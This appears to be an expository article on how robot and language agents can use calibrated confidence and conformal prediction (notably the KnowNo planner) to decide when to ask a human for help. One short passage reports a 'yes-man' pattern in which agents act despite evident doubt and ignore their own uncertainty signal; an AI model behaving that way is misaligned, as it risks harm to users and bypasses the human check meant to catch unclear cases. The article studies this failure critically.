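# Calibrated uncertainty as the trigger for asking humans for help in robot and language agents

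## The decision to act or ask for help

Robots and software agents often receive ordinary-language instructions that fit several actions, and must decide whether to act on their best guess or ask. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduces this problem with an example in which a person tells a kitchen robot to "place the bowl in the microwave" when there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. The person means the plastic one. Microwaving the metal bowl could damage the microwave or start a fire, while asking "which bowl?" would take a few seconds of the person's time.

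In most of these systems, a language model serves as the planner, the part of the agent that proposes the next action, such as "put the plastic bowl in the microwave". Other software turns the proposal into arm movements or, for an agent without a body, a call to some program. The policy is the whole rule that determines the agent's next move from its situation, including whether to ask for help. Many planners also give each candidate action a numerical confidence score. The score may look like a probability, but it may not match how often such actions are correct.

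### Four outcomes and what they cost

If the agent acts, it takes the right action or a wrong one. If it asks, the question was either needed or needless.

| Outcome | In the kitchen | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Right action | The plastic bowl goes into the microwave | None |
| Wrong action | The metal bowl goes in | The harm done, *L* |
| Needed question | The robot asks "which bowl?" with both on the counter | The person's time and attention, *c* |
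| Needless question | The robot asks "which bowl?" with only one bowl there | The same *c*, with nothing gained |

An agent over-asks when it asks for help although the right action was already clear, and under-asks when it acts although the right action was unclear. Under-asking is easy to miss because a robot that picks between the two bowls at random gets the plastic one half the time, and those trials look like successes. The ask rate, the share of steps or tasks in which the agent asks, doesn't show which of the two mistakes an agent makes. An ask rate of 30% is excellent if the 30% are the unclear cases and poor if they are a random sample. The rate also depends on whether it counts steps or tasks. One method that Ren and colleagues tested on a robot sorting toy food asked for help at 72% of its steps and at least once in every task.

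*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) separately penalizes a question for interrupting a person, for the time they spend answering, and for each period the task remains unfinished. The timing of the question also matters. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites experiments on people in which the result of a task depended on when the interruption came, and others that measured how long people take to recover from a badly timed interruption.

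Wrong actions vary widely in how much harm they do. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) contrasts an overly long answer, which wastes some time, with breaking down the wrong door, which nobody can undo. A household robot can make both minor and irreversible errors.

### The expected-cost rule

Let *p* be the probability that the agent's best candidate action is the right one. Acting goes wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*L*. Asking costs *c* every time; suppose for now that the answer always settles the matter. The agent should then ask when

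(1 − *p*)*L* > *c*,

or, rearranged, when *p* is below 1 − *c*/*L*.

Suppose a question takes 1 minute of the person's time and a ruined microwave takes 200. If the planner assigns the plastic bowl a probability of *p* = 0.9, the expected loss from acting is 0.1 × 200 = 20 minutes, so the robot should ask, and keep asking until *p* reaches 0.995. Now suppose the metal bowl is replaced with a second plastic one, so that a mistake only means 5 minutes of swapping bowls. With the same *p* of 0.9, the expected loss from acting is half a minute, which is less than the question takes, so the robot should act even though it is just as uncertain as before.

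*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) traces this idea to a rule that Chow published in 1970 for classifiers that may decline to answer. The rule is to abstain when the highest probability is below 1 − λ, where λ is the loss from abstaining if an error has a loss of 1. In the kitchen, λ is *c*/*L*. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) brought this kind of reasoning to software assistants, using a meeting scheduler called LookOut as its example. People seem to reason in a similar way. In *Act or Clarify?*, a model based on expected regret, which combines uncertainty with the relative losses of the options, explained people's choices between acting and asking a clarifying question better than versions that left out either factor.

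The simple rule assumes that an answer removes all doubt. Often it does not, because the question was badly chosen or because the person does not know either. Write *q* for the probability that the agent acts rightly after hearing the answer. Asking then costs *c* + (1 − *q*)*L*, and the condition becomes

(*q* − *p*)*L* > *c*.

The left side is the value of the information, which depends on what the agent will do with the answer. If a robot asks "are you sure?" and hears "yes", *q* equals *p* and the question has wasted a minute, however uncertain the robot was. The same inequality applies to learning to defer in machine learning. Lin and colleagues explain that a system should hand a case to an expert when its own expected loss exceeds the expert's expected loss plus a penalty for the query, and that these are not necessarily the cases where the system is least certain.

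It also matters whether the person can repair a mistake. If the agent drafts an answer to an ambiguous question and the user can write back "no, I meant the film", the loss from a wrong answer is only *k*, the trouble of reading a bad draft and correcting it. Asking is then worthwhile only if (1 − *p*)*k* > *c*. If correcting a draft is about as much trouble as answering a question, *k* is close to *c*, so that condition almost never holds and the agent should nearly always go ahead. This depends on the user noticing the error and on the error being reversible, and neither is true in the metal bowl example.

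Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) turned this arithmetic into a method called REVOIR in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*. A language model lists hypotheses about what the user wants and weights them. REVOIR then simulates the user's likely answers to several candidate questions, estimates how much better the agent would do after each, subtracts a penalty for asking, and asks only if the result is better than acting at once. On a benchmark of household planning with unstated preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of preferences, while an agent fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also scored about six points higher than an agent that always asked, presumably because it chooses which question to ask as well as whether to ask. When users could correct the agent afterwards, REVOIR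 often did not ask because the estimated benefit was too small, as the inequality implies. A second language model played the user in these experiments, so they do not measure how much real people mind the questions.

Many agents use a cruder rule and ask whenever the score falls below one fixed threshold. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Value of Information* that such thresholds need retuning for every task and ignore differences in stakes. The two kitchens are an example, since one needs a threshold of 0.995 and the other 0.8. The paper's value-of-information method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping.

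Even *c* is not constant. Wang and colleagues model one person who supervises several agents, each of which can search for a missing detail, ask for it, or carry on with work that does not depend on it. An agent with other work left may benefit from asking early, while it is still fairly likely to find the answer alone, because it can keep working until the person replies. But its question also delays every other agent waiting for the same person. Their scheduling policy, which accounts for these delays, cut total cost by 18–31% on average compared with three standard rules for when to ask. For one robot and one user, the simple rule is still a fair approximation, and estimating *p* is the harder problem.

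### When the probability is wrong

The agent does not know *p* and uses a confidence score in its place, so the rule gives the right decision only if the score is calibrated. This means that, for example, 80% of the actions to which the planner gives 80% confidence are right. In symbols, Pr(right | score = *p*) = *p* for every value that the score takes. If that holds, about a fraction 1 − *p* of the actions with score *p* are wrong, and the average loss from acting is (1 − *p*)*L*.

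Suppose the planner is overconfident and gives the plastic bowl 0.999 in a class of cases where it is right only nine times in ten. The rule calculates an expected loss of 0.2 minutes from acting, which is less than the minute a question takes, so the robot acts. The true expected loss is 20 minutes. Over 1,000 such instructions, the robot ruins about 100 microwaves and loses 20,000 minutes, when asking every time would have taken 1,000. If the planner is instead underconfident and reports 0.7 where it is right 999 times in 1,000, the robot spends a minute on each question to avoid an expected loss of 0.2 minutes.

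The rule can tolerate less error in the score when the stakes are higher, which is also when asking matters most. If the score overstates *p* by δ, the rule understates the expected loss from acting by δ*L*. When *L* is 200 minutes, overstating *p* by one percentage point understates that loss by 2 minutes, twice the time a question takes. When *L* is 5 minutes, the same error understates it by 3 seconds.

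A useful score has to be calibrated and also separate clear cases from unclear ones. Lin and colleagues point out that a planner that is right 80% of the time and gives every action a score of 0.8 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't show which actions are doubtful. Under the expected-cost rule, such an agent always asks if the threshold is above 0.8 and otherwise never asks.

Evidence on whether language models are well calibrated is mixed. Lin and colleagues cite work from 2022 in which sufficiently large models were roughly calibrated on multiple-choice questions when suitably prompted, but training on human feedback could make their reported confidence less reliable and more inflated.

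Ren and colleagues tested robots that relied on raw scores in a food-sorting task. One robot always executed the top-scoring option without asking for help, and it planned correctly in 41% of trials. Another added up the scores from the highest down until the total passed a target, and asked for help whenever this took more than one option. With the target at 75%, it asked at 87% of its steps. With the target at 58%, it planned correctly in 76% of trials, so the total was a poor guide to how often the robot would succeed. Part of that gap arises because the last option added usually carries the total past the target.

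Agents sometimes fail to ask for help for reasons other than a poor uncertainty score. Lin and colleagues describe a "yes-man" pattern in tests of robotic agents, which went ahead despite evident doubt about what they saw or could physically do. They note that the model may well produce a usable uncertainty signal that the policy ignores. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found a related problem in general-purpose reasoning agents, which asked for fewer clarifications at higher reasoning effort and did not get better at judging when to ask.

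### How earlier planners handled it

The first prominent robot planners built on language models had no principled way to decide whether to act or ask for help. SayCan, introduced in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022), scores each of the robot's skills by multiplying two probabilities. A language model estimates how likely the skill is to be a sensible next step for the instruction, and a learned value function estimates how likely the skill is to succeed from the robot's current position. The robot executes the highest-scoring skill and repeats the process until the top choice is "done". It has no option to ask for help, so if the two bowls scored 0.41 and 0.40, it would pick up the first, just as it would if the scores were 0.81 and 0.01.

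SayCan was still a considerable advance. On 101 instructions in a mock kitchen, human raters judged its plans correct 84% of the time and its execution successful 74% of the time. Ahn and colleagues reported trouble with ambiguous references, such as a request for a drink with caffeine, but did not measure how many failures a question would have prevented. They suggested that letting people inspect the scores SayCan gave possible actions could lead to more interactive robots.

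Inner Monologue, a follow-up to SayCan, added reports to the planner's prompt during the task on whether the last skill had worked, what was in the scene, and what a person had said. The planner could ask for help, but when it did so depended on how the prompt was written. According to Ren and colleagues, this approach needs careful prompt-writing to keep the robot from relying on people too much. They tested the same kind of trigger by having the model output "Certain" or "Uncertain". It did well at some success levels but gave users no way to require a higher one.

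Later work has taken two main routes. One leaves the planner unchanged and uses labelled past cases to correct its scores, chiefly through conformal prediction. This method turns the scores into a set of candidate actions that contains the right one at a rate the user chooses. Ren and colleagues built their planner, KnowNo, on it. Its user names an acceptable failure rate, which is easier than setting *L* and *c*, but putting a metal bowl in the microwave then counts the same as putting in a plastic one the user didn't want. The other route makes asking one of the agent's actions and trains the agent by reward, so that it learns when to ask without a preset threshold. Training can address the yes-man problem directly, because it shapes the decision as well as the score. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues object that trained methods typically assume a fixed burden on the user, although a question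 that is welcome at noon may be unwelcome at three in the morning.

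## How conformal prediction turns confidence scores into a set of actions

Conformal prediction measures how low a planner's confidence in the right action tends to fall. A developer collects *N* past cases, called the calibration set, and labels each with the right action. The planner scores the candidate actions in each case as it would in use. The developer chooses an error level ε, the failure rate the user will accept. The method then computes a single confidence cut-off from the scores, the labels and ε. In each new case, the agent forms a prediction set of the actions whose confidence reaches the cut-off. If the set holds exactly one action, the agent carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a human for help.

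*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) traces the idea to work by Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik in 1998. The version described here, split conformal prediction, dates from 2002 and keeps the calibration cases separate from the model's training data. The alternative, full conformal prediction, refits the model for every possible answer to every new case, which is impractical with a large language model.

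### The algorithm

The calculation has three steps.

1. For each calibration case, compute the score *s* = 1 − (the planner's confidence in the right action). A high score means that the planner was badly wrong.
2. Sort the *N* scores from smallest to largest. Let *k* = ⌈(*N* + 1)(1 − ε)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up, and let q̂ be the *k*-th smallest score.
3. In a new case, keep every action whose confidence is at least 1 − q̂.

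Suppose the developer has nine labelled cases and accepts an error level of ε = 0.2. The planner gave the right actions confidences of 0.95, 0.90, 0.88, 0.80, 0.75, 0.66, 0.52, 0.40 and 0.15. Subtracting each from 1 gives scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.12, 0.20, 0.25, 0.34, 0.48, 0.60 and 0.85. Since *k* = ⌈10 × 0.8⌉ = 8, q̂ is the eighth smallest score, 0.60, and the cut-off is 1 − 0.60 = 0.40. The kitchen robot then applies this cut-off to three new cases.

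| On the counter | Confidence in each candidate action | Actions kept | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plastic bowl and a metal bowl | 0.48, 0.44, 0.08 | Two | Asks "which bowl?" |
| One plastic bowl | 0.91, 0.06, 0.03 | One | Puts it in the microwave |
| Four containers, none clearly a bowl | 0.35, 0.30, 0.20, 0.15 | None | Asks what the person wants |

An empty set means that no candidate action scored as well as correct actions usually do, so the agent should ask a human for help.

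The same calculation can be read as a statistical test of each candidate action. For an action with score *s*, the agent counts the calibration scores that are at least as large as *s*, adds one, and divides by *N* + 1. The result is a p-value, which is small if *s* would be unusually high for a correct action. The agent keeps the action if the p-value exceeds ε. The metal bowl, with a confidence of 0.44, has a score of 0.56. Two calibration scores are at least that large, so its p-value is 3/10 and it stays in the set. The best container in the last case has a score of 0.65 and a p-value of 2/10, which does not exceed ε = 0.2, so the agent drops it.

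### Why the set contains the right action at the promised rate

Let *s* be the score of the right action in the new case. The agent cannot compute *s* because it doesn't know which action is right, but *s* still has a definite value. The right action is in the prediction set exactly when its confidence is at least 1 − q̂, which is the same as *s* ≤ q̂.

The proof assumes that the *N* calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Independent draws from a single source meet this condition. If no two of the *N* + 1 scores are equal, the new score is equally likely to hold each rank from 1 to *N* + 1, so its rank is *k* or lower with probability *k*/(*N* + 1).

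It remains to show that *s* ≤ q̂ exactly when the rank of *s* is *k* or lower. If *s* is below the *k*-th smallest calibration score, at most *k* − 1 calibration scores lie below it, so its rank is at most *k*. If *s* is above that score, at least *k* calibration scores lie below it, so its rank is at least *k* + 1. Therefore

Pr(right action in the set) = *k*/(*N* + 1) = ⌈(*N* + 1)(1 − ε)⌉/(*N* + 1) ≥ 1 − ε.

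This probability is called the coverage. In the example it is 8/10, exactly the target. When the scores are distinct, rounding up raises the coverage above the target by less than 1/(*N* + 1). Ties can push it higher. A planner that reports its confidence only in round numbers, such as 0.8 or 0.9, produces many ties and may ask for help more often than the error level requires. Adding a tiny amount of random noise to the scores removes the problem (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021, *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*).

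The *N* + 1 in the formula accounts for the new case. With 20 calibration cases and a 95% target, the formula sets the cut-off at the 20th smallest score, which gives a true coverage of 20/21, or 95.2%. A cut-off that only had to pass 95% of the calibration cases would be the 19th smallest score, and its true coverage would be 19/21, or 90.5%.

The formula also sets a minimum number of calibration cases. If *k* is larger than *N*, there is no *k*-th smallest score to use. Avoiding this requires ε ≥ 1/(*N* + 1), so an error level of 0.05 needs at least 19 cases and 0.01 needs at least 99. With 18 cases and ε = 0.05, *k* = ⌈19 × 0.95⌉ = 19. The new score has a one in 19 chance of being larger than all 18 calibration scores, which is more than 5%, so even the largest of them is too low a cut-off. By convention q̂ is then infinite, so the set contains every candidate and the agent always asks.

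Having only just enough cases is also a problem, because the cut-off then depends on the single worst one. If the developer in the worked example lowers ε to 0.1, one case in which the planner did badly raises q̂ to 0.85. The cut-off falls to 0.15, and the robot, which had kept none of the four containers, now keeps all of them.

The proof holds however the planner computes its confidence scores, as long as the scoring method is fixed before calibration. Angelopoulos and colleagues give the example of a developer who has two models and keeps the one with smaller errors on the calibration set. This breaks the guarantee because the developer used the calibration cases, but not the new case, to choose the model. The same thing happens when a developer tries several prompts for a language model and calibrates on the cases used to pick the best one. Exchangeability can also fail after deployment,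 for example when the robot moves to a different kind of kitchen.

The agent acts wrongly only when the set contains a single wrong action, which happens in at most a fraction ε of all cases. Because the guarantee covers all cases together, the error rate among the agent's unassisted actions can be higher than ε. If the agent acts alone in 40% of cases and ε is 0.2, up to half of those actions could be wrong without breaking the guarantee.

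### The guarantee for one calibration set

The 80% coverage in the worked example is an average over random draws of both the nine calibration cases and the new case. In practice, a developer draws one calibration set and uses its cut-off for thousands of instructions. The share of those instructions whose prediction set contains the right action depends on that one draw, so it may be above or below 80%.

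If the cases are independent draws from one source, the spread of that number has an exact formula. Replace each score with its percentile, the share of all possible cases whose right action scores no higher. When the scores have no ties, the percentiles of the *N* calibration scores are independent draws from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. The coverage that a given calibration set produces is the percentile of q̂, which is the *k*-th smallest of these draws. It therefore follows a Beta distribution:

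coverage of the calibration set in hand ~ Beta(*k*, *N* + 1 − *k*).

The mean of this distribution is *k*/(*N* + 1), which is the average guarantee. For nine cases and ε = 0.2, it is Beta(8, 2), and about one calibration set in five gives coverage below 70%. The spread shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√*N*. Angelopoulos and Bates calculate that with 1,000 cases and a target of 90%, coverage typically lies between 88% and 92%, and they suggest using about that many cases for most purposes.

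A developer who wants a promise about the calibration set in hand can buy it with a stricter cut-off. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, showed how to pick a level ε̂, smaller than ε, so that the coverage is at least 1 − ε for all but a small fraction δ of calibration sets. Ren and colleagues use this version for their robots. They choose ε̂ so that

1 − ε = Beta⁻¹(δ; *N* + 1 − *v*, *v*), where *v* = ⌊(*N* + 1)ε̂⌋.

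The right-hand side is the coverage that a calibration set falls below with probability δ, and the brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down. Ren and colleagues use 400 cases and δ = 0.01, so the guarantee fails for at most one calibration set in a hundred.

Guaranteeing ε = 0.15 on those terms requires an ε̂ of about 0.11, which makes q̂ the 357th smallest score instead of the 341st. An equivalent binomial condition from Vovk's paper helps explain the number. A cut-off that missed the right action 15% of the time would miss it in about 60 of 400 cases. It would miss 43 or fewer less than 1% of the time, so a cut-off that misses exactly 43 is strict enough. Average coverage rises from 85% to 89%, but the sets are larger and the agent usually asks more questions. For the same ε and δ, the size of these increases depends heavily on *N*, as the formula shows.

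| Calibration cases | Rank of q̂, average guarantee | Rank of q̂, guarantee for the set in hand | Average coverage with the stricter cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 86th | 94th | 93.1% |
| 400 | 341st | 357th | 89.0% |
| 1,000 | 851st | 877th | 87.6% |

Vovk also gives a simpler bound that needs no Beta or binomial tables, ε̂ = ε − √(ln(1/δ)/(2*N*)). When *N* is 400 and δ is 0.01, it subtracts 0.076 from ε, nearly twice the 0.04 that the exact formula subtracts. Ren and colleagues report that labelling 400 examples took about an hour and a half when each involved a single planning step. More labelling may therefore be less of a burden than a strict cut-off that interrupts the user for as long as the robot is in service.

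The stronger promise also needs a stronger assumption than exchangeability. Suppose someone shuffles ten fixed cases with different scores, calibrates on nine and tests on the tenth. The ten cases are exchangeable, and with ε = 0.2 the set contains the right action in 80% of shuffles. But the nine calibration cases determine the tenth, so the coverage for any given calibration set is either 100% or zero. Independent draws rule this out, but Lin and colleagues point out that independence generally fails for agents that act over many steps.

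### Coverage holds with bad scores, but small sets need good ones

The guarantee holds for any planner, even one whose confidence scores carry no information. Suppose a planner gives each of five candidate actions a random number between 0 and 1 as its confidence. With ε = 0.2 and a large calibration set, the cut-off is close to 0.2, because 80% of such random numbers exceed that. The prediction set contains the right action 80% of the time, as guaranteed. It also contains each wrong action 80% of the time, so the average set holds four of the five candidates. The chance that exactly one candidate passes is 5 × 0.8 × 0.2⁴, or 0.64%, so the agent asks for help more than 99% of the time.

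Ren and colleagues saw a mild form of this when they changed the language model behind a kitchen robot while aiming for a success rate of 85%. With Google's PaLM-2L, the planner succeeded in 87% of trials and asked for help in 67%. With OpenAI's GPT-3.5, it also succeeded in 87% but asked for help in 86%. GPT-3.5 was biased towards certain answer letters when choosing among lettered options, which made its confidence scores less informative. Calibration compensated by producing larger sets, so the user had to answer more questions.

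An agent can also ask needless questions because its planner is more accurate than the error level requires. Suppose the planner always gives the right action a confidence above 0.9 and every other action less than 0.1. With ε = 0.2, conformal prediction sets the cut-off above 0.9, at a level that about 20% of right actions fail to reach. In those cases the set is empty, and the agent asks for help it doesn't need. Lowering ε to 0.01 would lower the cut-off and remove nearly all of these questions, so a stricter error level can reduce how often the agent asks.

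Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman (2016), in *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels*, explain empty sets in the same way: they can appear when the classes are easy to tell apart relative to the coverage required. The paper proposes either filling an empty set with an ordinary classifier's single answer or gradually lowering the cut-offs until no set is empty. Filling the set would suit the excellent planner above, but it would be a bad idea for the robot facing four containers, whose best guess has a confidence of only 0.35.

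### When the sets are as small as possible

Sadinle and colleagues also prove which sets are smallest. Let *p*(*y*|*x*) be the true probability that action *y* is right in situation *x*. Among all rules whose sets contain the right action with probability at least 1 − ε, the smallest average set size comes from the rule

keep *y* if *p*(*y*|*x*) ≥ *t*,

with the same *t* in every situation. The value of *t* is the one that the true probability of the right action falls below in a fraction ε of cases. The theorem assumes that these probabilities do not pile up at exactly *t*.

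The proof uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma from hypothesis testing. Adding action *y* to the set for situation *x* raises the average set size by the probability of that situation, *p*(*x*), and raises coverage by *p*(*x*)*p*(*y*|*x*). The coverage gained per unit of size is therefore *p*(*y*|*x*), so adding actions from highest to lowest *p*(*y*|*x*) until coverage reaches 1 − ε gives the smallest average set size.

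The conformal rule has the same form, with the planner's confidence in place of *p*(*y*|*x*) and 1 − q̂ in place of *t*. If the confidence scores equal the true probabilities, its sets are about as small as possible, apart from the error in estimating the cut-off. Ren and colleagues suggest that large language models may come close to this condition because of how they are trained, but their result with GPT-3.5 shows that a model can be far from it.

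The condition is stronger than necessary. If the planner inflates its confidences but keeps the order of all actions across all situations the same, calibration moves the cut-off and the sets don't change. For example, reporting 0.999 whenever the true probability is 0.9 does no harm if the planner reports 0.999 only in those cases. The harm comes from scores in the wrong order, such as 0.95 for a guess between two bowls and 0.90 for an obvious choice.

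Minimizing average set size is a questionable goal for an agent that asks for help, because it can concentrate errors on unclear instructions. Suppose half of all instructions are clear, with true probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 for two actions, and half are unclear, with 0.55 and 0.45. With ε = 0.25, the optimal cut-off is 0.55. Every set then holds one action, and overall coverage is (0.95 + 0.55)/2 = 75%, as required. The agent never asks, and it is wrong on 45% of the unclear instructions, where it should ask. At ε = 0.025, the cut-off falls to 0.45, and the agent asks about every unclear instruction and no clear one. The error level therefore has to be low enough that high coverage on clear instructions cannot offset mistakes on unclear ones.

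Rare actions can have the same problem. In an example by Sadinle and colleagues, one class makes up 95% of cases, and the sets almost always include that class when it is correct but often miss the rare class. They fix this by setting a separate cut-off for each class. A household robot could do the same for actions that are seldom correct but very important, such as turning off the stove. It would need at least 19 labelled cases of each action for an error level of 0.05.

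A smaller average set size also does not guarantee fewer questions. In four cases, sets of sizes 1, 1, 1 and 5 average 2 and lead to one question, while sets of sizes 1, 2, 2 and 2 average 1.75 and lead to three. Ren and colleagues acknowledge this and propose, as future work, a version of conformal prediction that maximizes the number of single-action sets.

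## KnowNo: a planner that asks when more than one action remains

KnowNo ("Know When You Don't Know") puts conformal prediction between the language model that proposes a robot's next action and the software that moves the robot. Ren and colleagues, at Princeton University and Google DeepMind, presented it at the Conference on Robot Learning in November 2023. They believed it was the first use of conformal prediction for planning in language. The robot aims to succeed at the rate the user chooses while asking for as little help as that rate allows. Princeton Engineering's *How do you make a robot smarter?* (2024) explains that a user would tolerate far fewer errors from a surgical robot than from one that cleans up a living room.

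Most of the experiments used PaLM-2L, a Google model from 2023, as the planner. A current model would probably need to ask for help at a different rate, but the method works the same way with any model that reports probabilities for its next word.

### From an instruction to a question

The planner's language model receives a prompt that lists the objects in view, states the user's instruction and shows a few examples of possible next steps in other scenes. The model writes four possible next steps that differ in meaning. The software adds a fifth, "an option not listed here", shuffles the five and labels them A to E. The model then receives a second prompt with instructions to choose the correct option and answer with a single letter. The model's probabilities for the five letters are the confidence scores.

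In an example from Ren and colleagues, an apple and a dirty sponge lie on the counter, and the user says that "it" is rotten and asks the robot to dispose of it. The model gives 0.56 to composting the apple, 0.20 to putting the sponge in the landfill bin, 0.12 to putting the apple in the landfill bin, 0.08 to composting the sponge and 0.04 to the unlisted option. Composting the apple is correct, so if this scene is used for calibration, its score is 1 − 0.56 = 0.44. KnowNo sets its cut-off from the scores of a few hundred such scenes.

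In KnowNo's kitchen example, the confidence cut-off is 0.21. Putting the plastic bowl in the microwave has a confidence of 0.44 and putting the metal bowl there has 0.41, so both stay in the set. Recycling the plastic bowl (0.08) and throwing away the metal one (0.03) fall below the cut-off. Because two actions remain, the robot asks, "Which one, plastic or metal?"

The robot can turn the remaining options into a question instead of listing them. In a food-sorting task, simple rules turned the options "put peanut butter in blue plate" and "put peanut butter in green plate" into a question about whether the person likes peanut butter. In other tasks, the language model wrote the question from the set of remaining options. The person then picks an action from the set, or halts the robot if none of them is right. If the right answer is "an option not listed here" and that option is in the set,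 the person says what the robot should do instead. Separate control software carries out the chosen action.

The unlisted option keeps the statistical guarantee valid when the model writes a poor list. Conformal prediction can only guarantee that the set contains the right answer if that answer is among the candidates, and a list that left out the plastic bowl would break that condition. With the fifth option, there is always a correct letter. If the model often omits the right action, the unlisted option is the right answer in many calibration cases, and its low scores pull the cut-off down.

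A robot can use the same trigger for decisions other than whether to ask a human for help. According to *CovNav* (2026), Ren later applied conformal prediction to robots that answer questions about their surroundings, using the size of the prediction set to determine whether the robot needs to explore further.

### Why the model picks a letter

A more obvious way to score an action would be to take the probability that the model gives to the whole sentence describing it. A language model produces text in small units called tokens, and the probability of a sentence *y* with *k* tokens is the product

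*p*(*y*) = *p*(σ₁) × *p*(σ₂ | σ₁) × … × *p*(σₖ | σ₁, …, σₖ₋₁).

Every factor is at most 1, so longer sentences tend to score lower. If the model gives each token a probability of 0.9, a five-token action scores 0.59 and a ten-token action scores 0.35. A cut-off on these scores would therefore partly filter options by length. Paraphrases also lower scores. A model can describe putting a sponge away by mentioning the opening of the drawer first or last, and the two wordings divide the probability of a single action between them.

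With lettered options, every candidate is one token long, and the prompt asks for options that differ in meaning. Ren and colleagues tested how much this matters in a simulator, where a robot arm moved blocks and bowls of three colours around a table. Each instruction was vague in one of three ways. Some used a loose description, such as "receptacle" for a bowl or "navy" for blue. Others left the number open, as in "a few blocks". The rest left out the direction, as in "next to the green bowl" when the person meant a particular side. The researchers calibrated three kinds of score at the same error level, ε = 0.15.

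| Vague part of the instruction | Variance in option length | Ask rate, letters | Ask rate, sentence probability | Ask rate, probability corrected for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description | 1.52 | 18% | 32% | 36% |
| Direction | 2.81 | 69% | 82% | 88% |
| Number | 8.51 | 79% | 100% | 100% |

The damage was worst where the options varied most in length. For vague numbers, the average set grew from 2.17 options to 4.06 out of five, and the robot asked every time. Correcting for length by averaging the log-probability over the tokens did not help. Ren and colleagues suggest that the multiple-choice format removes the length bias and also makes the model's confidence more accurate. That is plausible, since language models have seen many multiple-choice tests in training, but the experiment can't separate that explanation from the problem of paraphrases.

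### The guarantee for a single decision

Proposition 1 in the KnowNo paper turns conformal prediction's guarantee about sets into a guarantee about task completion for a robot that plans once per instruction. If the robot calibrates for coverage 1 − ε and asks for help whenever its set does not contain exactly one action, then with probability 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, it completes at least a fraction 1 − ε of new tasks from the same source.

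The proof is short. Let *y* be the right action and *C* the prediction set.

- If *C* contains only *y*, the robot carries out *y*.
- If *C* contains *y* and other actions, the robot asks and the person picks *y*.
- If *C* does not contain *y*, the task fails. The robot either carries out the one wrong action in the set or asks, and the person, who finds nothing suitable, halts it.

The task therefore succeeds exactly when *y* is in *C*, and

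Pr(success) = Pr(*y* ∈ *C*) ≥ 1 − ε.

The inequality is the coverage guarantee for a single calibration set. KnowNo gets this guarantee by using Vovk's stricter cut-off. The argument assumes that the person answers correctly and that the robot can carry out the action they choose.

The allowance ε covers two kinds of failure, one much worse than the other. When the person halts the robot, the bowl stays on the counter and the user loses a little time. When the set contains only a wrong action, the robot puts the metal bowl in the microwave. Because the guarantee limits the combined rate of both failures, the risk of an accident is somewhat lower than ε suggests, though the proposition doesn't establish by how much.

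A robot that always asks also satisfies the proposition, so the useful comparison is how often two methods ask when they succeed equally often.

According to Proposition 1, the average set is also as small as possible if the model's scores are the true probabilities, which follows from the theorem by Sadinle and colleagues. Strictly, this result holds for the average coverage of about 89% that KnowNo's stricter cut-off produces, not for the 85% that the user asked for.

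### When several actions are acceptable

The proposition assumes one right action, but many requests have several. If someone asks for a soda and there is a Coke and a Sprite on the table, either may do. For these cases, the person who labels the calibration data marks every acceptable action, and the software keeps the one that the planner scored highest. If *Y* is the group of acceptable actions in scene *x* and *f*(*x*, *y*) is the confidence in action *y*, the label becomes

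*y*ₘₐₓ = the action *y* in *Y* with the largest *f*(*x*, *y*).

The software applies the same fixed function to every scene, so the relabelled cases are still independent draws from one source, and calibration goes ahead as before. The set therefore contains *y*ₘₐₓ with probability at least 1 − ε. Covering this one action is enough because the set keeps everything above a cut-off, so it contains some acceptable action exactly when it contains *y*ₘₐₓ.

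Targeting the acceptable action with the highest score raises the cut-off and shrinks the sets. When a user asked for a fruit and both an apple and an orange were on the counter, KnowNo's set held only the apple, so the robot could fetch it without asking. The robot can still ask needless questions. If the person would be happy with either a Coke or a Sprite and each scores 0.45, both pass the cut-off and the robot asks which one the person wants.

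Whether the robot should choose for the user is a matter of taste. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026), which applies conformal prediction to a vision-language model that checks a robot's candidate behaviours, leaves the choice to the user instead. Its score penalizes the model for omitting any suitable option, so the robot shows all the plausible choices rather than guessing an unstated preference. That makes sense for a person who has a favourite drink and forgot to mention it, but it means more questions for everyone else.

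### The rival triggers

Ren and colleagues compared KnowNo with five other ways of deciding when to ask. All but one start from the same list of lettered options.

Simple Set adds up the raw scores from the highest down until the total passes 1 − ε. For the rotten apple, with a target of 85%, it adds 0.56, 0.20 and 0.12 to reach 0.88, so it keeps three options and asks. KnowNo's cut-off of 0.21 would keep only the option of putting the apple in the compost.

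**Ensemble Set** adds up scores in the same way, but it gets them by querying the model 20 times with different examples in the prompt and counting how often the model picks each letter.

**Prompt Set** asks the model to write out the set of possibly correct letters itself.

**Binary** is the "Certain" or "Uncertain" label, which the model attaches to its most likely action.

**No Help** always carries out the top-scoring option.

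Prompt Set and Binary have no setting for the error level, so the user gets whatever success rate the prompt produces. Fine-tuning might have made both stronger, but when Ren and colleagues tried it with OpenAI's GPT-3, the model overfitted even with thousands of examples. The comparison therefore covers only the prompted versions.

### Simulated tabletop tasks

In the main simulation test, each method ran 200 trials for each of the three kinds of vague instruction, with a target success rate of 85%. The researchers' own random generator produced both the 400 calibration scenes and the test scenes, so the guarantee's assumption that both come from the same source held by design. Overall, KnowNo came closest to the target, while the other methods missed it by more as the instructions became more ambiguous. Prompt Set did worst, succeeding in only 35% of trials when the direction was vague.

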